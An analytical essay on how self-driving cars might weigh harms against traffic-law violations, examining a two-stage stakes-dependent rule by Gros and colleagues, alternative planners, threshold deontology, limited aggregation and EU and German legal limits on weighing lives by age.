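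A better method assigns each possible limit a probability and adjusts these probabilities after every answer, so it never rules out an amount completely. If one answer in ten is a slip, each answer makes the limits that fit it nine times as likely relative to the others (0.9 divided by 0.1). The mistaken answer about €1,600 would therefore make lower limits more likely, but asking the same question again and getting the opposite answer would cancel this out, and a third answer could settle the matter. Repeating questions makes the survey longer but prevents one slip from deciding the result.

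Real slips are probably more common on some questions than others. Someone whose limit is €2,000 will rarely hesitate over €100, but could easily answer either way at €1,950. Adaptive software mostly asks questions near a person's limit, because predictable answers add little information. People answer these questions least reliably, so the same people will look less consistent with adaptive software than with a fixed list of questions.

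The software can also detect only the patterns its model allows for. If the model assumes that legality has the same weight whatever the stakes, the software will stop asking about that weight after enough ordinary cases, even in scenarios where somebody may die. It would then miss a person whose limit falls from €2,000 to €500 in critical scenarios. To detect such changes, the survey needs some questions that do not depend on earlier answers. These should present the same trade-offs between damage and lawbreaking, from the same viewpoint, at every level of stakes, and a few should be repeated.

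## Decision rules that take the stakes into account

Even if a survey measured every moral weight correctly, a car would still need a rule for turning the weights into a choice, including when the stakes change. Gros and colleagues published such a rule with their choice study in December 2025. It gives strict priority to avoiding serious injury and uses separate weights for critical and non-critical outcomes.

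### The two-stage rule

In the first stage, the car sorts its options into a lower-harm group (no injury or a minor injury) and a higher-harm group (a severe injury or death). If the options fall into different groups, the car chooses the one in the lower-harm group and ignores everything else.

If both options fall into the same group, the car goes to the second stage. It scores each option by adding up the coefficients for all six attributes, using the non-critical model for the lower group and the critical model for the higher group, and chooses the option with the higher score.

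Participants in the main experiment never compared options from different groups, so their 2,088 answers provide no evidence for the first stage. Gros and colleagues based it on a pilot study with ten people, in which physical harm dominated every other attribute. Most people would probably accept breaking a traffic rule to save someone from a disabling injury. But the first stage also requires the car to cause lasting trauma and large-scale environmental destruction if this reduces a disabling injury to a small fracture.

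The rule needs a first stage of this kind because the two sets of coefficients come from separate models, each with its own zero point. A minor injury has a coefficient of −0.03 in the non-critical model, and a severe injury has a coefficient of 0.45 in the critical model. Anyone who compared these numbers directly would conclude that the severe injury is better.

### Running a red light to reduce an injury

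Suppose that a car can obey the law or run a red light, that running the light makes one person's injury one level less serious, and that nothing else differs. The published coefficients give these results:

| Effect of running the light | Score for obeying | Score for running the light | What the rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury becomes no injury | −0.01 | 0.10 | Run the light |
| Severe injury becomes minor injury | Not needed | Not needed | Run the light |
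| Death becomes severe injury | −0.70 | −1.42 | Obey |

In the first row, running the light scores 1.09 for the absence of injury and −0.99 for the violation, while obeying scores −0.03 for the minor injury and 0.02 for legality. In the second row, the options belong to different groups, so the first stage determines the choice. In the third row, running the light scores 0.45 for the severe injury and −1.87 for the violation, while obeying scores −0.70 for the death and nothing for legality.

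This car would run a red light to spare someone a small fracture, but it would let someone die rather than run the light and leave that person disabled. The critical model predicts that, of the people who choose one of these two actions, about 67 per cent would let the person die.

Participants are very unlikely to have wanted this, because they put physical harm first. The likely cause is the small number of critical tasks, as in the earlier bus lane case. The 0.72 gap between the two scores is only about 1.4 standard errors if the errors for injury and legality are independent.

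The low-stakes result is even less certain. The model predicts that 53 per cent would run the light, but the gap of 0.11 between the two options is only about a quarter of a standard error. The model also includes a slight preference for whichever option appears second on the screen, and at 0.12 this is enough to reverse the result.

A car that always chooses the option with the higher score ignores all of this. It treats a predicted majority of 53 per cent exactly like one of 99 per cent, and a small error in a coefficient can change what it does every time the same case arises. A fitted model can predict most answers in a survey and still produce absurd instructions in a case the survey didn't cover.

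A designer could fix this case by putting death in its own harm group, so that the first stage would choose the severe injury. But the designer would then be correcting the data with a judgement about what the answer should be, and adding another absolute priority that nobody has tested.

Another approach is to check the weights against a list of standard cases before using them. *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, a 2023 chapter by Evans, de Moura and colleagues, suggests calibrating the weights by agreeing on the desired result in each case and searching for weights that produce it. The red-light case would be a good one to include. Such checks can catch gross errors, but they settle only the cases where people already agree, and a car needs weights mainly for cases where they don't.

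### Who decides that a case is critical

Gros and colleagues expect the car to classify situations as it drives, using its sensors, its predictions and fixed thresholds for the probability and size of physical harm. They suggest that high speeds, vulnerable road users or an imminent collision could mark a situation as critical. If the presence of a vulnerable road user were enough, passing any cyclist would count as critical. Most driving in a Dutch city would then be critical, because cyclists are so common there.

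The classification also blurs the division of labour that makes an explicit goal function attractive. Regulators are supposed to choose the weights, and engineers are supposed to answer for the predictions. But if an engineer makes the collision predictor more cautious, the car uses the critical weights in more cases, so its priorities change even though the weights the regulator approved stay the same.

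In their discussion, Gros and colleagues describe the critical mode as a simplified logic that prioritises minimising harm, and they reserve the detailed comparison of attributes for low-stakes cases. But their formula compares all six attributes in the critical mode too. In the red-light case, following the simplified logic would save the person's life, while following the formula would not.

A case can also change category partway through. Gros and colleagues point out that braking may turn a critical situation into a non-critical one, and they want a goal function that can switch as events unfold. But switching can make the outcome worse. Suppose a car starts to swerve around a pedestrian while braking. Once it has slowed enough that the predicted injury is minor, the other set of weights applies and may favour returning to the lane. Each decision follows the rule, but the resulting path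 is worse than either staying in the lane or completing the swerve. To avoid this, the car would have to evaluate whole sequences of actions in advance.

### Uncertain outcomes and several victims

The two-stage rule requires each option to have one known outcome, but on a real road almost every manoeuvre has some chance of killing someone. If the car sorts options by their worst possible outcome, almost all of them fall into the higher group. If it sorts them by their most likely outcome, a manoeuvre with a 40 per cent chance of killing someone can count as causing no injury.

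A threshold between these extremes makes the car's choices change abruptly. Suppose an option enters the higher group when its risk of death exceeds 1 per cent. The car then chooses a risk of 0.9 per cent over one of 1.1 per cent, even if the slightly safer manoeuvre breaks several laws and destroys a bus shelter. But risks of 1.1 and 60 per cent fall in the same group. If the car codes both as "death", it will choose the 60 per cent risk over the 1.1 per cent risk to avoid entering a bus lane.

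Multiplying each coefficient in the critical model by the probability of the harm would not solve this problem, because an expected value depends on how much worse each harm is than no injury. Participants who saw critical tasks never saw anyone escape unhurt, so the model can estimate how much worse a death is than a severe injury, but not how much worse it is than no injury.

The same problem arises with the number of victims. Gros and colleagues define physical harm as injury to an individual or a group, but their four levels do not account for how many people are hurt. A car that must severely injure either one person or three would score the two options equally. Multiplying the score by the number of victims would make the car choose to injure three people. The coefficient for a severe injury is positive, so one severe injury would score 0.45 and three would score 1.35. A new experiment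 would need tasks that vary the number of victims and include an unhurt person alongside serious injuries.

### One case under several rules

Other rules respond to the stakes in different ways, as the case of the car behind the cyclist shows. The car has some chance of killing the cyclist if it stays in its lane, but crossing the solid line puts nobody at risk. As in the earlier invented example, a death counts for 100 penalty points and crossing the line counts for 5.

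| Rule | Risk of death above which the car crosses |
|---|---|
| Expected harm with constant weights | 5 per cent |
| Weight of the violation falls gradually from 5 to 2 as the risk rises to 10 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| Two-stage rule with a boundary at 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Ranked rules, life before law | Any risk at all |
| Ranked rules, law before life | Never |
| Several moral theories, life and law ranked equally | Never, unless death is certain |

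Someone who cares about both the cyclist and the law could accept any of the six rules. The rules agree about the extremes less than one might expect. A survey about deaths that are certain to happen could not show which rule people want.

### Weights that change gradually

A car could avoid the jump between two sets of weights by changing them gradually. In the table, the penalty for crossing the line is 5 − 30p, where p is the risk of death, until it reaches 2 at a risk of 10 per cent. The car crosses when 100p is greater than 5 − 30p, which happens at about 3.8 per cent.

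The designer has to decide which risk p describes. If each option's penalty for a violation depends on that option's own risk, a more dangerous option can receive a lower total penalty than a safer one. Suppose the penalty for a violation falls from 5 points to 2 as a manoeuvre's risk of death rises from 0 to 2 per cent. An unlawful manoeuvre with no risk then receives 5 points. An unlawful manoeuvre with a 2 per cent risk receives 2 points for the violation and 2 for the risk, or 4 in total, so the car chooses the more dangerous one. A sudden switch of weights has the same flaw. The two-stage rule avoids it only because its first stage removes the more dangerous option.

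To prevent this, all the options in one decision should have the same weights, which depend on the situation. The stakes of a situation are better measured by the risk of continuing on the present course, since that is the danger that might excuse a violation. They cannot be measured by the worst thing the car could do, because a car in a city can nearly always drive into a crowd.

Gros and colleagues did not estimate weights of this kind. They leave interactions between attributes, such as the type of harm and its probability, to later work. Fitting a curve would mean testing several levels of risk, which would take more data than comparing two groups. Before any car used the weights, designers could run simulations to look for reversals like the one above. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* includes a simulated environment in which governments, manufacturers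 or passengers can see how different trade-offs change the car's behaviour, although its abstract does not mention weights that vary with the stakes.

### Ranked rules

Ranked rules extend lexical priority to a list of considerations. People have to agree on the order of the list, which is easier than agreeing on how much of one consideration outweighs another. The order stays the same whatever the stakes.

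*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reviews several planners that rank ethical rules or principles and finds that they don't account for uncertainty, because they assume each action has a known result. Another planner deals with uncertainty about what others will do by assuming the best, assuming the worst or trying to avoid blame, but it doesn't use probabilities.

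In an experiment by Kolker and colleagues, a planner that strictly ranked one person's life above another's made the same choice regardless of the size of the risk to each. The experiment used a story from moral philosophy about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he would have to take it without permission, and she might then die for lack of it. When the planner ranked Hal's life above Carla's, it had him take the insulin, because any chance of saving him justified the risk to her. When it ranked her life first, it had him wait at home, because no risk to her was acceptable.

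One way to soften a ranking is to treat small differences in risk as ties. Suppose that the car ignores differences of less than one in a thousand, and that it has three options:

| Option | Risk of death | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Severe |
| B | 0.8 in a thousand | Minor |
| C | 1.6 in a thousand | None |

B beats A, because their risks count as equal and B's violation is smaller. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the difference in risk between them is too large to ignore. The car has no best option, and its choice depends on the order in which it compares the three. A fixed boundary between harm groups avoids such cycles, which is one point in favour of the two-stage rule.

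### Planning by expected harm

A car that minimises expected harm does not need to classify cases, because the range effect already makes a violation matter less when somebody may die. But it does need a credible estimate of how much worse a death is than a minor violation, and the choice study cannot provide one.

Kolker and colleagues object to putting all harms on one scale. If an injury counts −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they say does not match intuition. With a larger ratio, it would take more injuries to equal a death, but for any finite ratio some number would be enough.

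Evans and colleagues combine expected harm with a switch for emergencies. They deny that a car can make moral decisions and want it only to behave in ways that people find acceptable. In their scheme, everyone on the road has a claim to safety. Experts set the strength of each claim, called its valence, in advance according to categories such as age group or type of road user.

During ordinary driving, the car scores each action on how far it advances along its route, how well it obeys the traffic code and how much distance it keeps from other people. A person's valence multiplies the penalty for getting close to them, so the car slows down or moves away sooner when it approaches someone with a strong claim. The valences do not change with the stakes.

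If the car predicts that every available action will lead to a collision, it stops considering progress and distance. For each person k, it estimates the harm h from a collision as:

h = c × |v₁ − v₀|

Here v₀ and v₁ are the person's velocities before and after the impact, and c is a vulnerability constant that depends on the type of road user and the kind of collision. The same change in velocity therefore counts as more harmful for a pedestrian than for someone inside a car. The car calculates the person's expected harm by multiplying the harm in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results.

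The car then needs a way to combine the harms to different people, and Evans and colleagues offer three. Suppose one manoeuvre gives three people expected harms of 6, 1 and 1, and another gives them 4, 3 and 3. A utilitarian car chooses the first, because the total is 8 instead of 10. A car that follows their "contractarian" rule, based on the philosopher John Rawls, chooses the second, because the worst-off person suffers 4 instead of 6, but only if a harm of 3 is below a danger threshold for the other two people. The third rule multiplies each person's harm by a measure of inequality. If that measure is the distance from the average harm, an action that harms everyone equally scores zero, the best possible score, however severe the harm.

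The switch depends on whether the car can avoid a collision, regardless of its severity. So a choice between two gentle bumps counts as a dilemma, but a small chance of killing a cyclist does not. This fits the earlier comparison with medical triage.

The contractarian rule also gives the law more weight as the stakes rise, which is the opposite of what participants' ratings suggested. In ordinary driving, the car can weigh breaking the traffic code against other considerations, but in a dilemma it must always obey the code, because a victim could otherwise complain that they were harmed because the car broke the rules. The car must also never use the pavement, since people there had no part in creating the danger. This ban conflicts with the view of most respondents to the Law Commission, who accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision.

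Evans and colleagues give formulas but no results from simulations or road tests. They note that setting the danger threshold would require detailed data on how severely people are hurt in collisions, and most of that data is in private databases. They also propose fitting the ethical weights to specially selected dilemmas, and the car would then use those weights in ordinary driving too. If people's priorities in a crash differ from their priorities in ordinary driving, the car would apply the crash priorities to both.

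### Planning under several moral theories

Kolker and colleagues designed their planner for cases in which people disagree about the right moral theory. It takes several theories at once, such as one that counts deaths and another that forbids stealing, and lets the people responsible rank some above others or treat them as equal.

The planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For every possible outcome of a plan, it checks whether the decision would seem wrong in hindsight. Under a given theory, an outcome counts against a plan if another plan could have turned out better and already had better prospects when the decision was made, so bad luck alone is not enough. A judgment based on a higher-ranked theory can override an objection based on a lower-ranked one. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total probability of outcomes that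 would justify regret, which Kolker and colleagues call the plan's non-acceptability.

In their test, Hal had to survive for 200 minutes, and the planner could revise its choice every ten minutes. When Hal's and Carla's lives ranked equally, the planner had him take the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raised this to 0.237, but he still took it. When the rule allowed stealing with compensation, the planner had him leave the larger of two possible payments, and non-acceptability was 0.147, although that run also ranked Carla's life below his.

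The planner takes into account how likely regret is, but not how serious it is. Suppose life and law rank equally in the cyclist example. Under the planner's published definitions, crossing the line makes regret certain because it always breaks the law, while staying in the lane leads to regret only if the cyclist dies. The car therefore stays even at a 90 per cent risk of death. If life ranks above the law, the car crosses even if that risk is one in a billion. Neither ranking lets the car break a minor rule to avoid a large risk but obey it when the risk is tiny, which is presumably what most people would want.

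An extension of the planner may be more useful for cars. Kolker and colleagues worried that a system could keep doing good and never finish its job, like an investment program that donates to charity until the company is bankrupt. They therefore limit the resources a plan can use for moral behaviour and discard plans that exceed the limit. In traffic, this limit could stop a car from giving way for so long that it never arrives.

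Speed is a serious obstacle. The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and a laptop solved each version in less than a tenth of a second. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the current method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A designer might use it to examine a few difficult cases in advance, but it would be too slow to steer a car through a busy junction.

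### Updating the weights

Whatever the rule, its first set of weights will contain mistakes, and people's values will change. Gros and colleagues propose correcting the weights through a Socio-Technological Feedback (SOTEF) Loop, which consists of four connected processes:

| Process | What happens |
|---|---|
| Governance | Authorities set legal and moral limits and revise them as expectations change |
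| Design | Researchers turn public preferences into rules for the car's behaviour |
| Development | Engineers build the system and check that it meets the specifications |
| Operation | People use and configure the system, and their experience informs the other three processes |

Next, they plan to show people simulations of the car's decisions and the reasons for them, such as which attributes took priority. Participants would say whether they agree. Consistent disagreement about legality, for example, might mean that the model needs an interaction, a curved value function or a new attribute.

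This would probably catch the red-light error, because people who watched a car let someone die to avoid a traffic violation would object. It would be harder to work out what to change. The model may give legality too much weight in critical cases, may give death too little, or may not account for a violation being more acceptable when it saves a life. Correcting any one of these would fix the simulated case, but each correction would have different effects in other cases. Researchers would need to vary one attribute at a time in follow-up simulations, much as in the tests for a real change of weight.

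Feedback from real traffic is skewed because people notice crashes but not the millions of close passes that hurt nobody, even though the small risks add up. If regulators adjusted the weights after every prominent accident, the car would gradually be tuned to prevent accidents like the latest one. Reports on the car's operation should therefore include how often it took a given risk as well as how often someone was hurt.

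Someone also has to decide whose feedback the loop uses. Gros and colleagues expect weights to differ between countries and propose repeating the experiment in each. A car that drives from the Netherlands into Germany might then switch to different weights at the border, just as drivers already adjust to different speed limits.

The proposal fits an idea from the group's earlier review of automated driving, in which Gros and her co-authors wanted humans to be "before the loop". People would exercise control when they design and govern the system, instead of taking the wheel in an emergency. Some cars learn to drive directly from camera images, so they have no explicit goal function to update. For these cars, the researchers suggest using explicit rules to select the training examples and to test the finished system, for instance on whether it stops at crosswalks. A stakes-dependent rule could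 be useful as such a test even if no car used it to choose an action.

### Legal limits

Public preferences can shape a car's weights only within the law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, the regulation prioritizes protecting human life and forbids discrimination by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. Germany's road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), similarly bars a car from weighing lives by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another.

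The two-stage rule violates this prohibition when it uses the coefficients for age. Suppose a car must either kill someone over 80 or severely injure someone aged 20 to 49, with everything else equal. The death scores −0.70. The injury scores 0.45 for the harm and −1.77 for the victim's age, or −1.32 in total, so the rule selects the older person's death. If both people were the same age, it would select the injury.

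The conflict is sharpest in critical scenarios, where the victim's age mattered more to participants than in non-critical ones. The law also depends on the stakes, but in the opposite direction, because its bar applies when lives are at risk.

A designer could comply by keeping age in the model while estimating the weights, then deleting the age terms from the scores the car uses to choose. This is better than removing age from the data and estimating the model again, provided that the tasks separate the attributes well enough. Removing age from the data would be a mistake because other attributes might then absorb its effect. For instance, if the tasks with young victims also tended to involve serious violations, legality would be given some of the weight that belongs to age.

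Valences raise the same issue if they include age or gender. Giving cyclists a higher valence than car occupants is easier to defend, because it concerns how someone travels. Moral responsibility is a less clear case, since it concerns what a person did rather than who they are. Physical vulnerability is harder still, because an older pedestrian is more likely to die from a given impact, so a car that predicted injuries accurately would give older people more room. The car would be using a personal characteristic to predict harm without treating one life as more valuable than another, and courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

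It is also legally uncertain whether software may decide by counting lives. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) discuss an ancient example in which two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one. Under German criminal law, the sailor who pushes the other off acts illegally but may go unpunished, because the law does not require people to sacrifice themselves. On the conservative view, this excuse applies only to someone whose own life is in danger. A programmer is not in danger, so the excuse would not cover writing software that sacrifices one person to save others.

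Paulo and colleagues think this view has a serious drawback, because a car that is legally forbidden to choose may let both people or groups die when it could have saved one. Shipwrecks are rare, whereas people drive every day, and programmers have time to think that a drowning sailor does not. They suggest that states' duty to protect life, which the European Court of Human Rights recognises, might even require the car to choose. They also point out that legislators can change the law in response to public preferences, as long as the new law respects constitutional rights.

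Those preferences may be closer to the ban on weighing personal characteristics than they appear in the Moral Machine. Paulo and colleagues describe experiments in which Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that a car should treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between children and elderly people, 96 per cent wanted the car to save the children. That share fell to 22 per cent when they could also choose equal treatment, which 77 per cent did. The wording exaggerated this change, because the equal-treatment option was the only one that did not mention killing. In a second study without that flaw, 39 per cent would save the young and 61 per cent would treat both groups equally. But 82 per cent still wanted to save the larger number of people.

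The choice study by Gros and colleagues did not offer equal treatment as an option, so participants who thought age should not matter could express this only by ignoring age in every task. A survey that offered this option from the start could show how many people would prefer a car that does not consider age.

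## Whether moral weights should depend on the stakes

Whether a car's weights should depend on the stakes is a matter for moral argument, and surveys alone cannot settle it. If a well-designed survey found that people give a traffic violation less weight when somebody may die, the shift could reflect a good moral reason or only alarm at the thought of a death, and the answers would look the same. People could also keep their weights constant when there is a good reason to change them. Threshold deontology and limited aggregation are the best-developed views on which the stakes matter in their own right, while consequentialists can reply that constant weights are enough.

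### Duties that give way

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even if they would lead to a better outcome. In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) describes a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. In a second case, a man can stop nuclear bombs from killing everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by killing an innocent bystander who has the detonator inside his body. An absolutist forbids both killings. A threshold deontologist forbids only the first, because on this view a duty can be overridden once enough harm is at stake.

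The threshold can be the same for every duty, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls the second version a sliding scale, on which it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Similarly, a self-driving car would need a greater danger to justify mounting the pavement than to justify entering a bus lane.

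A sliding scale may not require any change in the weights. With the earlier penalties of 100 points for a death and 5 for crossing the solid line, the car crosses when the risk of death exceeds 5 per cent. With the same weights, a violation twice as serious would require a risk above 10 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Amartya Sen, makes the more general point that a sliding scale may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does.

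A threshold does change the weights if the duty stops counting above it, as under the threshold rule described earlier. Johnson denies that duties vanish in this way. She compares the man with the bombs to a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars. If the man kills one person to save 10,001, each saves a net 10,000 people. We would admire the entrepreneur for acting with joy but worry if the man did. Johnson thinks the man should feel "tragic remorse", a term she takes from Stephen de Wijze, because even though he did the right thing, he compromised a person's dignity and the duty not to kill still applied to him.

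A car cannot feel remorse, but its manufacturer can report what the car did and compensate anyone it harmed. If Johnson is right, the car should also keep preferring a lawful manoeuvre to an equally safe unlawful one, however high the stakes. But her argument is about killing, and it may not extend to minor offences such as driving in a bus lane, since hardly anyone would feel tragic remorse about those.

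### Where to put the threshold

The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible when it would save enough people. Alexander (2000), the best-known critic of this view, argues in *Deontology at the Threshold* that it is hard to justify any particular threshold, such as a thousand lives rather than 900 or 2,000.

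*Deontology and the Arbitrary* develops this objection with a series of cases in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. The number of hostages rises from 1 to 400. A threshold deontologist thinks the murder is wrong at the start of the series and right by the end, so it must become right somewhere in between.

One reply is that a wise person can judge where the cut-off lies. But on a deontological view, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, so that person has no common measure for comparing it with the number of hostages. A more popular reply is that the boundary is vague, like the one between red and orange. This makes the cut-off less sharp but no less arbitrary, because someone still has to explain why the change happens between roughly 50 and 60 hostages and not between 7 and 20.

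Another possible reply comes from a debate about which beings have moral status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends the view that crossing a threshold brings a moderate rather than a radical change. For cars, this view would favour small changes in weight. If the penalty for a violation falls from 5 points to 4 at a certain risk, a slightly misplaced threshold makes little difference. The reply does not help to defend a threshold at which the penalty falls to zero.

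The objection is much weaker for traffic law than for murder. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* contrasts the hostages with a driver who speeds along deserted roads to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how serious the emergency has to be, but they know what to discuss, because speed limits and the drive to hospital both serve to protect life and limb. Lawmakers can use that purpose to identify a reasonable range and pick a limit within it. A limit of 50 km/h is arbitrary compared with 49, but not compared with 150. A regulator could use the same approach to set a threshold for excusing a car's violations.

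The same reasoning makes the threshold less necessary, because a car that predicts danger well can compare the danger of obeying such a rule with the danger of breaking it.

Thresholds also create odd incentives. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves a thousand others, and that 999 are in danger. Someone could make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger, and then save all thousand. An automated planner could do something similar without any bad intention. Suppose that each percentage point of risk of killing the cyclist carries a 1-point penalty, and that crossing the solid line carries a 5-point penalty, which disappears once the predicted risk exceeds 1 per cent. At a risk of 0.9 per cent, staying in the lane adds 0.9 points and crossing adds 5. But the car could speed up until the predicted risk reached 1.1 per cent and then cross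 without penalty. If speeding up adds a 0.1 per cent risk of death, the whole manoeuvre adds only 0.1 points, so a planner that looks several steps ahead will choose it.

A designer can prevent this by making the car ignore any danger it created. A threshold deontologist could likewise refuse to count people whom the agent has put in danger. This blocks the trick, but it doesn't explain why the thousandth person should make so much difference.

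### Harms too small to count

Limited aggregation is the view that many moderately serious harms to different people can together outweigh a death, but trivial harms cannot, however many people suffer them. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have defended versions of it. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Kamm with first outlining the version that Voorhoeve (2014) worked out in detail in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*

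Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks whether a health service should ever prevent some number of paraplegias instead of saving one young adult's life, and then asks the same about mild headaches that last a day. He reports an online survey that put both questions to 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list:

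| Could enough paraplegias outweigh a death? | Could enough headaches? | View that fits | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Utilitarianism | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| No | No | Always help the worst off | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | None of these | 0.8% |

Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative, even of philosophers, because people interested in the problem were probably more likely to answer.

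He decides which harms count by asking what a person could reasonably put first. Someone who can prevent only one of two harms, his own paraplegia or a stranger's death, may choose to spare himself, although saving the stranger would be admirable. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Each headache therefore counts for nothing when a life is at stake, and so a billion headaches also count for nothing.

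On Voorhoeve's view, whether a harm counts depends on the stakes, and no constant weights can reproduce this. A headache counts against another headache but not against a death. A constant weight for headaches would have to be positive, so enough of them would outweigh a death. The view applies most naturally to delay, discomfort and small losses of property, which happen to particular people. It applies less clearly to lawbreaking, which often has no victim of its own. The two-stage rule of Gros and colleagues is less subtle, because it always puts avoiding a severe injury ahead of any amount of lasting trauma. Voorhoeve would ask whether the trauma is serious enough to count against the injury.

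### Inconsistent choices

Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, discusses an objection by Joe Horton. Suppose that two lost fingers are as bad as one lost limb, two lost limbs as bad as one paraplegia, and two paraplegias as bad as one death. A harm counts against another that is up to two steps worse, so limbs count against a death but fingers do not. A hospital can help only one group of patients:

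| Choice | First group | Second group | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
| 2 | 100 paraplegias | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |
| 3 | 1 death and 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

Five lost limbs outweigh a death, since four limbs would equal it, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred paraplegias, since 400 fingers would equal them. It seems to follow that the hospital should also help the second group in choice 3. But if the hospital had started with one dying patient on one side and a thousand people about to lose a finger on the other, it would have chosen the dying patient, because fingers don't count against a death. If a hundred people facing paraplegia then joined the dying patient, and only five people facing the loss of a limb joined the other side, it would be absurd for the hospital to switch sides.

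Hart agrees that this would be absurd and concludes that the hospital should help the first group in choice 3. This means that two groups can win when combined even though each would lose on its own. He also shows that every version of limited aggregation has this feature. If the hospital compares the death with the fingers and the paraplegias with the limbs, the first group wins both times, so the result depends on how the hospital pairs the patients.

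Hart thinks this is less troubling than it looks, because value often depends on combinations. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. The comparison is only partly convincing. Footballers affect how well their teammates play, but one patient's injury does not become less serious because someone on another ward is dying. A defender of limited aggregation has to say that one patient's dying changes what the hospital owes the others.

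The pairing problem has practical consequences for automated cars. A manufacturer could evaluate each encounter separately or the software's behaviour over a whole year, and under limited aggregation that choice could change whom the cars protect.

Risk makes this problem worse. Voorhoeve's 2015 paper considers only certain outcomes, but the outcomes of a car's choices are almost never certain. The earlier close pass saves ten seconds and carries a one-in-ten-billion risk of killing the cyclist. For a single pass, the cyclist's claim to avoid such a tiny risk seems weak enough for ten seconds to count against it. Over a hundred billion passes, about ten cyclists will die, and ten-second delays do not count against a death. Each pass is then permissible even though the policy of making them all is not.

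A defender of this view could judge only the policy as a whole, but then it is hard to see how anyone could be allowed to drive to save a little time. The alternative is to discount each person's claim by the probability of harm. Small conveniences could then outweigh deaths as long as nobody knew in advance who would die, which is close to what the view was meant to rule out.

### The case for fixed weights

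Consequentialists can explain much of what seems to depend on the stakes without changing any moral weights. Because of the range effect, a violation that decides an ordinary case barely matters when someone could die. Lowering the violation's weight as well would make the car count the danger twice.

Lowering the penalty for crossing the solid line from 5 points to 2 changes the car's decision only when the risk of death is between 2 and 5 per cent. With either penalty, the car stays in its lane at 1 per cent and crosses at 10 per cent. The designer has to justify the 3-point reduction for the cases in between. If crossing the line does less harm in emergencies, perhaps because other drivers can see the danger and make room, then the car's estimate of the harm should be lower. If crossing does as much harm as before, the lower penalty leaves part of that harm out of the decision.

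Weights that vary also waste resources. In an earlier example, people accepted up to €2,000 of damage to avoid a violation when the passenger would be unhurt, but only €500 when the passenger would die. Suppose that a fleet follows these preferences in one case of each kind, and that neither choice affects anyone's injuries:

| Policy | Passenger unhurt | Passenger dies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
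| Varying weights | €1,800 of damage, no violation | Violation, avoiding €600 of damage | 1 violation, €1,800 |
| Choices swapped | Violation, avoiding €1,800 of damage | €600 of damage, no violation | 1 violation, €600 |

The swap saves €1,200 and leaves the injuries and the number of violations the same. Anyone who still prefers the first policy must think that a violation is less bad when somebody dies anyway, and it is hard to see why it would be. The argument is weaker when the violation saves a life, because people may regard that as a different kind of act. But a designer can represent this difference with an attribute for the purpose of the violation and keep the weights constant.

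A designer can use constant weights without adopting utilitarianism. A formula that counts only deaths cannot distinguish killing a patient for his organs from diverting a trolley, because one person dies and five survive in both cases. A formula that also includes features of the act can give a large penalty to using someone's body as a means. However, the penalty cannot be absolute, because saving enough lives will outweigh any finite penalty.

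The least attractive consequence is that enough headaches outweigh a death, a claim that about 95 per cent of Voorhoeve's respondents rejected. Consequentialists can answer that people accept such trades all the time. Someone who drives to a pharmacy for aspirin takes a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian to cure a headache, and if enough people do this, a pedestrian will die. Few of us think they should all stay at home. This is a strong reply for car designers, since nearly all their decisions are of this kind. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks that taking a tiny risk with a stranger's life differs morally from choosing a certain death.

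The fixed-weight view also depends on correct magnitudes, which the available studies do not provide. If a car's predictions are poor, a consequentialist could approve of a crude emergency rule because it would lead to fewer mistakes. That would justify simplifying the car's decisions, but it would not show that the law matters less when lives are at stake.

### What surveys can justify

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that no amount of data about people's values can show by itself what a machine ought to do. They call this inference from "is" to "ought" the naturalistic fallacy. Adding the premise that machines should reflect people's actual values would not help, because people cheat, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

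Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had picked a well-behaved crowd, which was an ethical choice. Kim and colleagues make the same point about the Moral Machine. Its scenarios left out race, so they could not pick up racial prejudice, but leaving it out was also an ethical decision that the data could not have justified.

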